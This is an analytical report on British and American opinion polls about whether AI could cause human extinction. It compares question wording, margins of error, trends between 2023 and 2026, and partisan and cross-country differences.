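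The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a disaster nobody has experienced. Their message test did not examine any of these explanations. It also only compared the messages with one another, so even the weakest theme might persuade some people. Each theme had three messages, so one weak message could lower the theme's average considerably, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

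People can believe something without being moved to act on it. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone might still find a petition to protect children more compelling because it seems more likely to succeed. The test is therefore good evidence that fear of extinction has little political force in America, but weak evidence that Americans don't have that fear. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that about 60% of people have consistently told various pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI. They take this as a sign that warnings have failed to move the public, but the steady figure also counts against the idea that people invent their answers.

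The ranking of causes is a better test of the objection. Nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and AI all appear as causes of extinction in YouGov's British list from 2023, Rethink Priorities' open question and YouGov's American questions about concern. Of these five, the first three always ranked highest, in varying order. If the rankings were random, all three polls would share the same top three only 1 time in 100, since there are ten ways to choose three causes from five. AI ranked below asteroids in both British polls but above them in the American one.

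That rules out random answers, but people may still have given the question little thought. Those who have never thought about extinction still know about Hiroshima and Covid, and have probably heard of the *Terminator* films, so they could produce a similar ranking on the spot. The total can also stay stable while many individuals change their answers. If 17% chose AI in two successive polls, they might be the same people or two entirely different groups. A pollster could find out by asking the same respondents again several months later.

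Answers also change with the news, which is further evidence that people are not answering at random. After Russia invaded Ukraine, only the share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose sharply. People who were guessing would not have changed their answers so selectively. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov reported that Britons were increasingly worried about its impact.

Changing one's mind in response to news is often sensible, so opinions that shift with the headlines aren't necessarily shallow. The invasion did make nuclear war more likely, and for someone who knows little about AI, a warning from the people who build it is a reason to take the danger more seriously. It would be stronger evidence of shallow opinion if concern fell once the coverage stopped, even though nothing had made AI safer. The 8-point drop in American support for a pause may be a small example.

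Some people also say they have acted on the warnings. In Opinium's poll for LBC, around a third of 18-to-34-year-olds said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of recent coverage. This is a small change, but it suggests that their concern extends beyond answering a survey.

The objection is therefore partly right. Many people probably feel a general unease about AI and have a rough idea that other dangers are more pressing, but work out a specific answer only when a pollster asks for one. If so, the exact percentage depends heavily on the question, but how people rank the dangers and the direction in which answers to the same question shift are more likely to reflect real opinions.

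## Whether belief has risen since 2023

A poll question can show a change in opinion only if the same pollster has asked it at least twice in the same words. By that standard, there is good evidence that between early 2022 and June 2023 more Britons came to see AI as a likely cause of human extinction, but almost no evidence about what happened afterwards. No British poll question about extinction from AI has known results from both 2023 and September 2026, when a new round of warnings was widely reported. General worry about AI has probably grown over those three years, but people can become more worried about their jobs or privacy without thinking extinction any more likely.

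Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest implausible trends. In December 2025, 75% of adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reported that only 19% of 2,000 adults surveyed by the research company Censuswide considered AI a "threat to humanity". A different question, perhaps one that let people pick their worries from a list, is a far more likely explanation than a fall of 56 points in ten months while warnings about AI were mounting.

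### Questions asked more than once

Five repeated measures relate to extinction or to how soon very capable AI might arrive. The margins of error in the table use the simple formula for a change between two polls, and assume 2,000 respondents where the exact number is unknown.

| Pollster and answer | Earlier result | Later result | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | 7% (January 2022) | 17% (June 2023) | +10 | 2.0 |
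| YouGov: humanity's survival is the first thought about AI | 17% (May 2023) | 18% (autumn 2023) | +1 | 2.4 |
| Public First: AI as smart as a human will exist by the end of the 2030s | 49% (March 2023) | 47% (2024) | −2 | 3.1 |
| Public First: AI as smart as a human already exists | 21% (March 2023) | 20% (2024) | −1 | 2.5 |
| Public First: AI is developing faster than expected | 38% (March 2023) | 54% (2024) | +16 | 3.0 |

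Only the first row, a series that began at 5% in 2016, is about what people think could cause human extinction. YouGov noted that AI was the only listed cause whose share had risen since February 2022. This makes it less likely that AI's share rose simply because people ticked more boxes in 2023, since that should have raised the shares of some other causes too.

The campaigners who publicised YouGov's January 2025 poll left out AI's share, which would show whether the 2023 jump lasted. With samples of just over 2,000, a result between 15% and 19% would be indistinguishable from the 17% of June 2023. A result of 10% would mean that most of the rise had disappeared within 20 months.

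Both readings of YouGov's question about first thoughts come from 2023, so they reveal nothing about the three years that followed.

### Public First's surveys of 2023 and 2024

Public First surveyed 2,003 UK adults between 8 and 14 March 2023, more than two months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. It ran a second survey of over 2,000 people in 2024, in partnership with the Center for Data Innovation, and finished before Rishi Sunak called that year's general election. The second survey repeated some questions exactly and changed others, apparently including those on extinction and takeover.

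In 2023, 21% put the chance that "an advanced AI" could cause human extinction in the next hundred years at 10% or more. In 2024, according to Public First, 24% thought there was a greater than 10% chance that "a superintelligence" would do so. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.6 points for a change between these two results. The reported rise is 3 points, but because of rounding, the true difference between the samples could have been anywhere from 2 to 4 points, so the result would be borderline even if the questions had been worded identically.

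The changes in wording could have pushed the figure either way. "Superintelligence" sounds more threatening than "advanced AI", which could have raised the figure. But a superintelligence might never exist, and a careful respondent would give a lower estimate to allow for that. An answer of exactly 10% also met the threshold in 2023 but not in 2024. In 2024 Public First also asked about AI alongside other dangers, with asteroids on about 14% and climate change on about 34%, and people may have adjusted their answer on AI to fit the others.

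The 2023 figures can also mislead because Public First gives both 21% for the whole sample and 27% for people who expressed an opinion. Comparing the 27% with the 2024 figure of 24%, which describes all UK adults, would wrongly suggest that belief had fallen.

The figures on takeover are even harder to compare. In 2023, 29% chose an advanced AI trying to take over or destroy human civilisation as an important risk, from a list that also included unemployment and military robots. In 2024, 38% thought that a superintelligence built in the next 30 years would be likely to try to destroy human civilisation. People in 2024 were asked to suppose the machine existed and judge this one outcome, whereas those in 2023 could skip it and choose more familiar worries. People also tend to tick too few items on such lists, which could account for the whole 9-point difference.

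So neither result shows that belief rose, but they make a large rise over that year unlikely, unless the new wording hid one. The statement on extinction and the summit both came between the two surveys, and chatbot use spread rapidly, yet the share of people who saw at least roughly a one in ten chance of extinction stayed between a fifth and a quarter.

The questions that Public First did repeat give mixed results. The share of people who said AI was developing faster than they had expected was 16 points higher in 2024, a rise of about five times the margin of error. But the date by which people expected AI to match human intelligence did not get earlier. Perhaps people who had been surprised by ChatGPT did not see it as a step towards a human-like mind. About half the respondents in both years said that an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, and a chatbot's ability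 to write good essays does not obviously bring AI closer to feeling them.

Respondents were also about a fifth more likely than in 2023 to choose negative emotions to describe how they felt about AI. A relative increase of that size would take the share who said they felt scared, for example, from 17% in 2023 to about 20%. Curiosity was still the most common answer.

### General worry about AI

YouGov's headline finding in an article published on 18 September 2026, after a week of warnings, was that Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI. This is the most direct claim by a British pollster that opinion has moved, but the impact of AI includes much besides extinction. For example, someone who has just lost a customer service job can be far more worried about AI's impact than in 2023 and still regard extinction as science fiction.

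People have other reasons to worry. ONS (2026), a release from Britain's Office for National Statistics, found that the negative effects adults most often expected AI to have on their lives were difficulty in telling whether news is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and cybercrime (63%). The job market has also worsened. *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, by the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University, reports that 54% of UK adults were worried about employment in 2026, up 13 points in a year, and that one in three thought AI could put their own job at risk.

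Several surveys that ask whether AI brings more risks than benefits point to a modest rise in general worry. In a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 people, reported in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 52% saw more risks than benefits, compared with 48% in October 2023. If the earlier sample was of similar size, the margin of error for the change is about 3.1 points, so the 4-point rise is probably more than chance. However, the 2023 figure may have come from a different pollster or a differently worded question. The Work Foundation also concludes that UK adults increasingly believe the risks outweigh the benefits.

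The official statistics show how much results depend on the choice of survey. ONS (2023) examined adults' views of AI's benefits and risks in the run-up to the summit, and ONS (2025) did so again in August 2025. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* quotes an ONS finding that 38% of adults thought AI brought more risks than benefits. That is 14 points below Deltapoll's result on what sounds like the same question. A gap of that size between two surveys is much larger than a rise of 4 points over three years, so a trend has to be measured within a single series.

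In Public First's surveys, surprise at the speed of AI rose far more than the share of people who saw a substantial chance of it causing human extinction. Even an accurate headline about growing worry is therefore weak evidence that more people believe AI could cause extinction.

### Two bursts of warnings

The warnings of May and June 2023 centred on a single sentence that gave no probability or date. The 2026 warnings lasted longer and were more specific. Clubic reports that more than 1,200 employees of the large American AI labs signed a letter in late July calling for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI race to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

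LBC also reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that month that there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. King Charles spoke of "existential dangers" if AI fell into the wrong hands. President Trump, however, used the word "hoax" about the risk of extinction, and the French company Mistral AI accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition.

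One might expect the second burst to have had the larger effect on opinion. A one in ten chance of death within ten years is much easier to grasp than a sentence about global priorities, and it came from somebody whose job is to study the danger. On the other hand, people who had heard similar warnings in 2023 and were still alive three years later may have paid less attention. Respondents may also suspect the companies' motives. (In France, a quarter of adults dismissed the warnings from laboratory staff as marketing.)

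The polls cannot show which effect was larger, because only the first burst has measurements from before and after, and even then ChatGPT was released between them. In 2026, YouGov asked on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was realistic, and Public First ran a survey for Politico a few days later. Both polls came after the warnings had begun, and neither has a known British result from before the warnings.

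A good baseline would have to date from before the July letter. Two earlier questions would do, if the pollsters repeated them word for word. Ipsos found in September 2023 that 19% thought extinction from AI was likely. With 2,000 respondents in a new poll, the margin of error for the change would be

1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81/5,098 + 0.19 × 0.81/2,000) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 points. A result of 22% or more would therefore be good evidence of a rise, provided that Ipsos used the same randomly recruited panel.

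YouGov could also repeat its December 2025 question about a threat to humanity. With samples of about 1,200, total concern would have to rise from 75% to at least 79% to exceed the margin of error. For the share who were "very concerned", a rise from 29% to 33% would be enough. That share might be more revealing, because it would include any of the 45% who were "somewhat concerned" and became very concerned, a change that would not affect total concern.

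YouGov has made this kind of comparison in the United States, where concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not conservatives between 2023 and September 2026. Since the trend differed even among Americans, it isn't safe to assume that British opinion followed the American average.

### People who say the warnings made them use AI less

In an Opinium poll for LBC, published in late September 2026, almost one in four adults said the warnings had made them stop using AI or use it less, which seems to show that the warnings had a direct effect. Priya Minhas of Opinium told LBC that the wider debate was "cutting through" and affecting behaviour as well as attitudes. LBC does not give the number of respondents or the fieldwork dates.

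This is weak evidence that the warnings caused the change. Respondents can easily report that they use AI less, but to know why, they would have to know what they would have done without the warnings. Someone who had been losing interest in a chatbot for months because it kept making mistakes might still sincerely accept the more impressive reason offered in the question, that the warnings put them off.

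In the June 2026 poll for King's College London, 42% said they were already deliberately limiting how much AI they used, largely because of privacy and security. If 57% of those people had agreed three months later that they were using AI less because of the warnings, the result would have been 24%, about what Opinium found, even if nobody had changed their habits in September. The real overlap was probably smaller, and some people surely did react to the news, but the Opinium poll alone cannot show how many.

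The age difference in the poll is also ambiguous. The figure for people aged 18 to 34, around a third, may be higher because the warnings frightened them more, or because more of them use AI and so could cut down. If, hypothetically, 80% of young adults and 50% of older adults used AI, and 40% of the users in each group cut down, the poll would show 32% of young adults and 20% of older adults cutting down, even though the warnings had affected users of every age equally.

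People's use of AI and their opinions of it may each affect the other. In a YouGov survey that TechRadar reported in early October, 69% of former AI users had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 34% of daily users. Some former users may have stopped because they disliked the companies, while others may have come to dislike them after stopping, when they no longer benefited from the products.

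A stronger test would record how often the same people used AI before and after the warnings, ideally from logs rather than memory, and compare people who had heard the warnings with similar people who had not. A cheaper test would ask a random half of a sample whether they had cut down on AI because of the warnings, and the other half whether they had cut down because of the cost. If similar shares of both halves said yes, their answers would be very weak evidence of why they had cut down.

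Opinium also found that 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. On the most powerful systems, 37% wanted to pause development until stronger safeguards were in place and 18% wanted to stop it, a total of 55% if these were separate answers to one question. In Public First's survey two years earlier, 40% had wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, according to the full survey report. Slowing development is different from pausing or stopping it, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily show that opinion has hardened since 2024.

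Comparing other figures suggests no change, but this comparison is no more reliable than the one that suggests a rise, because the three questions differ. Public First found that 20% thought banning new research into AI was a good idea in 2023, and in 2024 it found that 17% wanted an immediate ban. In 2026, 18% told Opinium that they wanted to stop development of the most powerful systems.

### Whether the alarm lasted into October

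Alarm about AI might last if laboratories kept reporting dangerous incidents, just as fear of nuclear war lasted after Russia invaded Ukraine. But it might fade within weeks if the subject dropped out of the news.

The October polls do not show whether belief has risen. In TechRadar's report on AI companies, published on 2 October, soon after the warnings, 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of them, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 50% for large technology companies in general. These figures measure opinions of companies rather than belief in the risks, and they come without an earlier figure for the same question.

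Censuswide's 19%, reported the same month, is closer to the subject because it refers to a threat to humanity, but it is also a single reading. The survey was mainly about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, and 34% said they would not be comfortable giving AI any control. Respondents thinking about whether to let software spend their money may have had little reason to think about human extinction.

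In late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that people were especially concerned about privacy and trust, and that half the population still used AI every week. These findings fit equally well whether fear of extinction had given way to everyday worries or had never been the main worry, even in September. In the June poll for King's College London, before the September warnings, privacy and security were already the main reasons for limiting the use of AI.

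Weekly use by half the population is also compatible with Opinium's finding, because someone who went from using a chatbot every day in August to twice a week in October has cut down but still counts as a weekly user.

None of these October polls is known to repeat a September question about extinction. YouGov could find out whether the alarm lasted by asking again, in the same words, whether AI ending all human life is a realistic prospect. Even without a result from before the warnings, a clear fall from the 10 September figure would show that some of the belief recorded that week did not last.

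## British and American answers compared

In one week of September 2026, a single pollster asked Britons and Americans the same question about whether AI might destroy humanity, and their answers were almost the same. But separate polls can make Americans look three times as fearful as Britons or only a quarter as fearful, depending on which two are compared.

### One questionnaire in six countries

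The best evidence is the survey that London-based Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026 in the UK, the US, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Over 2,000 adults in each country answered the same questions online, so differences between countries cannot be due to wording or date. irtafax puts the margin of error at 2.2 points per country.

Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian version of Politico's article, reports that nearly two thirds of respondents in both the UK and the US saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The American figure was 63%, and the British figure, the highest in any of the six countries, was between about 60% and 65%. The British figure was therefore within about 3 points of the American one, and the margin of error for a difference between two samples of this size is also about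 3 points.

Where press reports give only the range across all six countries, the table's British column uses that range. The American figures for small or no risk come from Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency.

| Answer | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Probably below 17% | 17% |
| At least a moderate risk | About 60–65% | 63% |
| A small risk or none | 22–33% | 22% |
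| Pause development | 51% | 48% |
| Continue development | 31–40% | 31% |
| Accept falling behind other countries for safety | 53% | 43% |

Americans may differ from Britons at the extreme end of the scale. An average of 12% across the six countries said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% of Americans. If that is a simple average, the other five countries averaged 11%. The UK could still have matched the American figure, but the other four would then have averaged only 9.5%. It is more likely that fewer Britons than Americans gave this answer and more chose "significant" or "moderate" instead.

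The UK had the highest support for a pause in AI development of the six countries, at 51%, compared with 48% in the US. The margin of error for this difference is 3.1 points, so it could easily be chance. It may also partly reflect how many people had an opinion. In the US 22% didn't know, compared with at most 19% in the UK, where 51% wanted a pause and at least 31% wanted development to continue. Among those who took a side, 61% of Americans and between 56% and 62% of British people favoured a pause, so British opinion may even have been slightly less favourable to one.

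Britons and Americans differ most clearly on international competition. topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek version of the same article, reports that 53% of Britons would accept falling behind other countries in AI to put safety first, compared with 43% of Americans. This 10-point gap is more than three times the margin of error. Another 37% of Americans would take risks to stay ahead.

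The difference doesn't show that Britons are more afraid of AI. Most of the leading laboratories are in the US, so Americans were being asked to give up a lead, while Britons had much less to give up because Britain is already behind. Two people who agree about the danger could answer differently if one of them had more to lose.

Both publics were also polled days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call to slow down. The comparison is fair if these warnings affected both countries about equally. If they got more attention in the US, where the companies are, they may have temporarily inflated American alarm, and in a quieter month Britons might have been more worried than Americans.

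Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the US, dismissed the results as a typical panic about technology. He pointed out that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and argued that people feared it before they had much experience of it. Spain gives him some support, because respondents there were less worried than those in most of the other countries. But so were respondents in Germany, where at least a third rarely or never used AI. Six countries are far too few to settle this, and comparing users with non-users inside each country would be a better test. His argument also applies about equally to the UK and the US, so it explains little of the difference between them.

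### Other surveys of both countries

Britons and Americans answered the same questions in two other surveys, though neither survey covered extinction. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey by Mandate in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Dessewffy published this the day after Coxon resigned, so respondents must have answered before the main September warnings. Assuming samples of 1,000 in each country, the 4-point gap between the UK and the US would be within the margin of error, but the 11-point gap between the UK and continental Europe would be outside it.

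In its own nine-country survey, YouGov similarly found that people in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia were consistently more likely to be negative about AI than people in five Western European countries.

On AI in general, Britons resemble Americans more than they resemble their neighbours. Belief that AI might destroy humanity doesn't follow quite the same pattern, because France was level with the English-speaking countries in Public First's survey. These findings are compatible, since a French respondent may think AI has done little harm so far and still expect it to become dangerous, and about four in ten French respondents in Mandate's survey were neutral or undecided about AI's merits.

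None of these surveys shows whether the gap between the two countries has changed over time. Public First also ran paired surveys in 2023, of about 2,000 adults in the UK and 2,052 in the US. It could measure the trend in each country by repeating a question from those surveys in both.

### Concern about a threat

In December 2025, 75% of British respondents told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. No pollster is known to have asked Americans the same question word for word. The closest American result comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, in which 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

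The two results are nearly the same, but the British poll came nine months before the September warnings and the American one came after them. If the warnings raised concern in both countries, a British poll in late September would have found more than 75%, making Britons look a little more worried than Americans. On the other hand, "human survival" is a narrower phrase than "humanity", so some people might be concerned about a threat to humanity without fearing for its survival.

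Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac's School of Computing and Engineering stressed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Britons seem to feel the same way. In a 2024 Public First poll, far more said that a superintelligence would be used to create weapons than said that it would turn against civilisation.

These results help explain a larger gap. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race, 29 points below the British figure of 75%.

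Americans' answers suggest that the gap comes mostly from asking about the "end" instead of a "threat". In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, 76% of voters said AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. The milder wording produced a figure 30 points higher than YouGov's in the same country and year. The two polls aren't perfectly comparable, because the AI Policy Institute asked what voters believed and YouGov asked how they felt. But the difference in wording is enough to account for the whole 29-point gap between the British and American answers.

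YouGov repeated its question to Americans about the end of the human race in November 2023, and 43% were concerned. If that poll had about 1,000 respondents, the fall from 46% was within the margin of error, even compared with YouGov's larger April sample of 20,810. Neither this result nor the British answers that year about what comes to mind when people think of AI suggests that the Center for AI Safety's statement had a lasting effect. By September 2026, concern in the American series had reached 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

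Britain has no equivalent of YouGov's American series, which asks how concerned people are about AI ending all human life. On 10 September 2026 YouGov asked Britons whether that outcome was realistic. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, even though they come from the same company and month.

### How false contrasts arise

Four other American polls are easy to compare with British results. Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say* quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, and Android Central reports a poll that YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023. The AI Policy Institute's poll also asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement.

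| American result | British result | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 61%: AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023) | 19%: extinction from AI is likely (Ipsos, September 2023) | US 42 points higher |
| 53%: AI is likely to destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) | 19%: extinction from AI is likely (Ipsos, September 2023) | US 34 points higher |
| 70%: reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority (AI Policy Institute, 2023) | 48%: same proposition (Public First, summer 2023) | US 22 points higher |
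| 4%: AI is the likeliest cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) | 17%: AI is one of up to three likeliest causes (YouGov, June 2023) | UK 13 points higher |

The polls in the first pair asked different questions, although Ipsos carried out both in the same year. The Americans were judging whether harm to civilisation was possible, and the Britons were judging whether something worse was likely. A person in either country who thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will bring down banks and governments, and no chance that it will kill everyone, should say yes to the American question and no to the British one.

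Slashdot also shows how a poll's wording can change as it is passed on. The Reuters passage it quotes describes the same 61% as believing that AI "could threaten civilization" and that it "poses risks to humanity". A risk to humanity does not necessarily threaten civilisation, and neither phrase means extinction.

The British 19% is better compared with the 27% of registered voters who told The Argument, an American magazine, in the early summer of 2026 that extinction from AI was likely. This reduces the gap from 42 points to 8. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the nearly three years between the polls, and some may come from leaving out people who aren't registered to vote. In Public First's September survey, people who had voted for neither Donald Trump nor Kamala Harris in 2024 seem to have been less alarmed than either candidate's supporters, so a sample of voters probably slightly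 overstates alarm among all adults.

### Why the likelihood figures differ so much

The gap between the Yahoo/YouGov result and the British 19% is harder to explain, because both come from likelihood questions. "Destroy humanity" is a little vaguer than "extinction", but that is unlikely to account for a 34-point difference. The later date of the Yahoo/YouGov poll cannot explain the whole gap either, because in April 2023, only five months before the Ipsos poll, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race.

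The answer scale probably explains part of the gap, because 27% of Ipsos' respondents chose the middle answer or said they didn't know. But many of them would surely have said "unlikely" if pushed to choose.

American polls also disagree with one another. Yahoo and YouGov found 53% in October 2025, and The Argument found 27% about seven months later, 26 points lower, though warnings about AI were growing louder during that period. Half of the Americans who expected AI to destroy humanity are very unlikely to have changed their minds, so the difference must come mostly from how the pollsters worded the question, what answers they offered and whom they asked. These also differ between the American polls and the British one. The gap between the two countries is 8 points with one American poll and 34 with another, so comparing these polls can't measure the real difference.

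Britons may still be less likely than Americans to expect human extinction. In the April 2023 poll, 18% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause. Two months later, YouGov found that only 9% to 11% of Britons thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime. Most adults can expect to live for more than ten years, so the British figure should have been higher, but it was little more than half the American one.

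This suggests that Americans are more willing to say humanity's end is near, whatever the cause, perhaps partly for religious reasons, since 62% of them thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. That would fit Public First's finding that an unusually large share of Americans said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. This tendency would raise American answers to any question about how likely extinction is, even if Americans were no more afraid of AI than Britons.

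The Yahoo/YouGov poll also asked about loss of control, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Since 53% thought AI would destroy humanity, at least 10% must have expected loss of control but not destruction. British pollsters have not asked about loss of control so directly. The closest British figure is from December 2023, when 42% told YouGov that an AI smarter than any human would treat people poorly. That figure isn't comparable with the American 63% either, because an AI that nobody can control might still treat people well.

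### Choosing one cause or three

Britons look more fearful than Americans in only one of the four pairs, the Rethink Priorities pair. The main reason is probably that British respondents could choose up to three causes of extinction, while Americans chose only the most likely one.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people who each rank their top three causes, AI might come first for 4, second for 6 and third for 7. A pollster who allows one answer would report 4% for AI, and a pollster who allows three would report 17%. These match the American and British results, but in this example both come from the same people.

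The ranking of causes is easier to compare. Nuclear war came first in both polls, with 42% in the American one. AI came last of the five threats named in the American poll, just below pandemics, which had 8%. In the British poll, AI came below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. The dates also matter, because Rethink Priorities ran the American poll six weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement, and YouGov began the British poll the day after it.

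YouGov put its own list to Americans in August 2025, which would give a closer match in wording. The right British poll to compare it with would be the one from January 2025, only seven months earlier. Using the British 17% would be misleading, because that figure was more than two years old by August 2025.

British and American answers look much alike when people have to think of causes of human extinction for themselves, as in the open questions from the Existential Risk Observatory and from Elsey and Moss.

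### The same proposition with different results

The remaining pair of polls used nearly identical wording, based on the Center for AI Safety's statement, and came out in the year it was published. Support was 70% among American voters but 48% among British adults.

The British poll gave people ample opportunity not to take a side, and 80% of those who did take one agreed. If the American poll pushed more people to choose, the results could be 70% and 48% even if the two publics held the same opinion. The American poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, wanted to show that voters are worried, which may also have affected the result. In the same poll, 86% of respondents said AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. If that question came first, it would have made people more inclined to agree. Public First named no outside sponsor for its poll.

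Different outlets' reports of a single poll can create a false contrast. Of Public First's American respondents, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Sputnik reported that 78% saw some risk, which included the 15% who thought the risk was small. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds warned of "moderate risk", although only 26% had chosen that answer and 37% had chosen a greater risk. Anyone who compared Sputnik's 78% with the British "nearly two thirds" would find a gap of more than 10 points, even though the two countries had given almost the same answers.

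On questions with the same wording and date, British and American answers about whether AI is dangerous are within about 5 points. Americans may be noticeably more likely to call disaster almost certain. The share willing to fall behind for the sake of safety is 10 points higher in Britain.

### Whether politics divides Americans more

How much Americans divide along political lines depends heavily on what the pollster asks. The table compares left and right, which the polls define differently. The AI Policy Institute and the last YouGov row use party, Public First uses 2024 vote, and YouGov's question about the end of humanity uses ideology. The Blaze published Public First's figures for each side. The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

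| Question | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (AI Policy Institute, 2023) | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Public First, September 2026) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| At least a moderate risk that it will (Public First, September 2026) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Pause development (Public First, September 2026) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
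| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, September 2026) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The Blaze emphasised how closely Harris and Trump voters agreed, and the same share of each group chose the most extreme answer. The 11-point gap between them comes mainly from the next level down, where 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk. If each group had about 700 people, the margin of error for that gap would be about 5 points, so it is very probably real. Even so, a clear majority of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

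Trump and Harris voters disagree more about what to do. Trump voters were almost evenly split over a pause, with 44% for it and 40% against, while Harris voters favoured one by 58% to 28%. Nearly half of Trump voters also said the US shouldn't let other countries get ahead, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. They were more likely than Harris voters to call the warnings from laboratory staff a marketing ploy.

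The widest gap between British and American answers is on whether AI's risks are very serious, but that question covers all risks, including jobs and scams, not just extinction. YouGov also asked it from 18 to 21 September, several days after Public First had finished its poll, so Trump's supporters had had more time to hear that he had called the warnings a hoax. It is hard to say how much this affected the answers, because no poll asked the same question before and after he spoke.

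Most of this division seems recent. In 2023, Republicans were if anything slightly more likely than Democrats to say AI could threaten the human race. YouGov's series on the end of humanity shows that concern has risen since then among liberals but not conservatives.

There is less evidence about party differences in the UK. Digi24 reports that wariness about rapid AI development was largely shared across parties in Europe and Canada and was slightly more partisan in the US, but it gives no British figures by party. Public First's results also show a slight partisan difference in the US, while YouGov's show a larger one.

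Older British polls suggest, if anything, the opposite pattern, with Leave and Reform UK voters slightly more likely than others to name AI as a cause of extinction. But respondents in those polls were choosing among causes that included climate change, so the results are poor evidence about who fears AI more.

Dessewffy calls left-wing hostility to AI Anglo-American rather than European, which groups Britain with the US. But his claim is about attitudes to AI as a whole, and Britain could have a left-right divide over AI without having one over extinction. A Labour voter may be hostile to AI because it threatens wages and enriches a few companies, and be no more afraid of extinction than a Conservative.

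Americans appear to be more politically divided than Britons over the danger AI poses to humanity, but this comparison relies on one survey's summary of British opinion. Public First could test it by publishing its British results broken down by 2024 general election vote. A fair test would group the parties into two broad camps, as the American figures do, because comparing only Green and Reform UK voters would exaggerate British division.

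If Britons do turn out to be less divided by party than Americans, that may not last. Americans also barely differed by party in 2023, before the president took a side.
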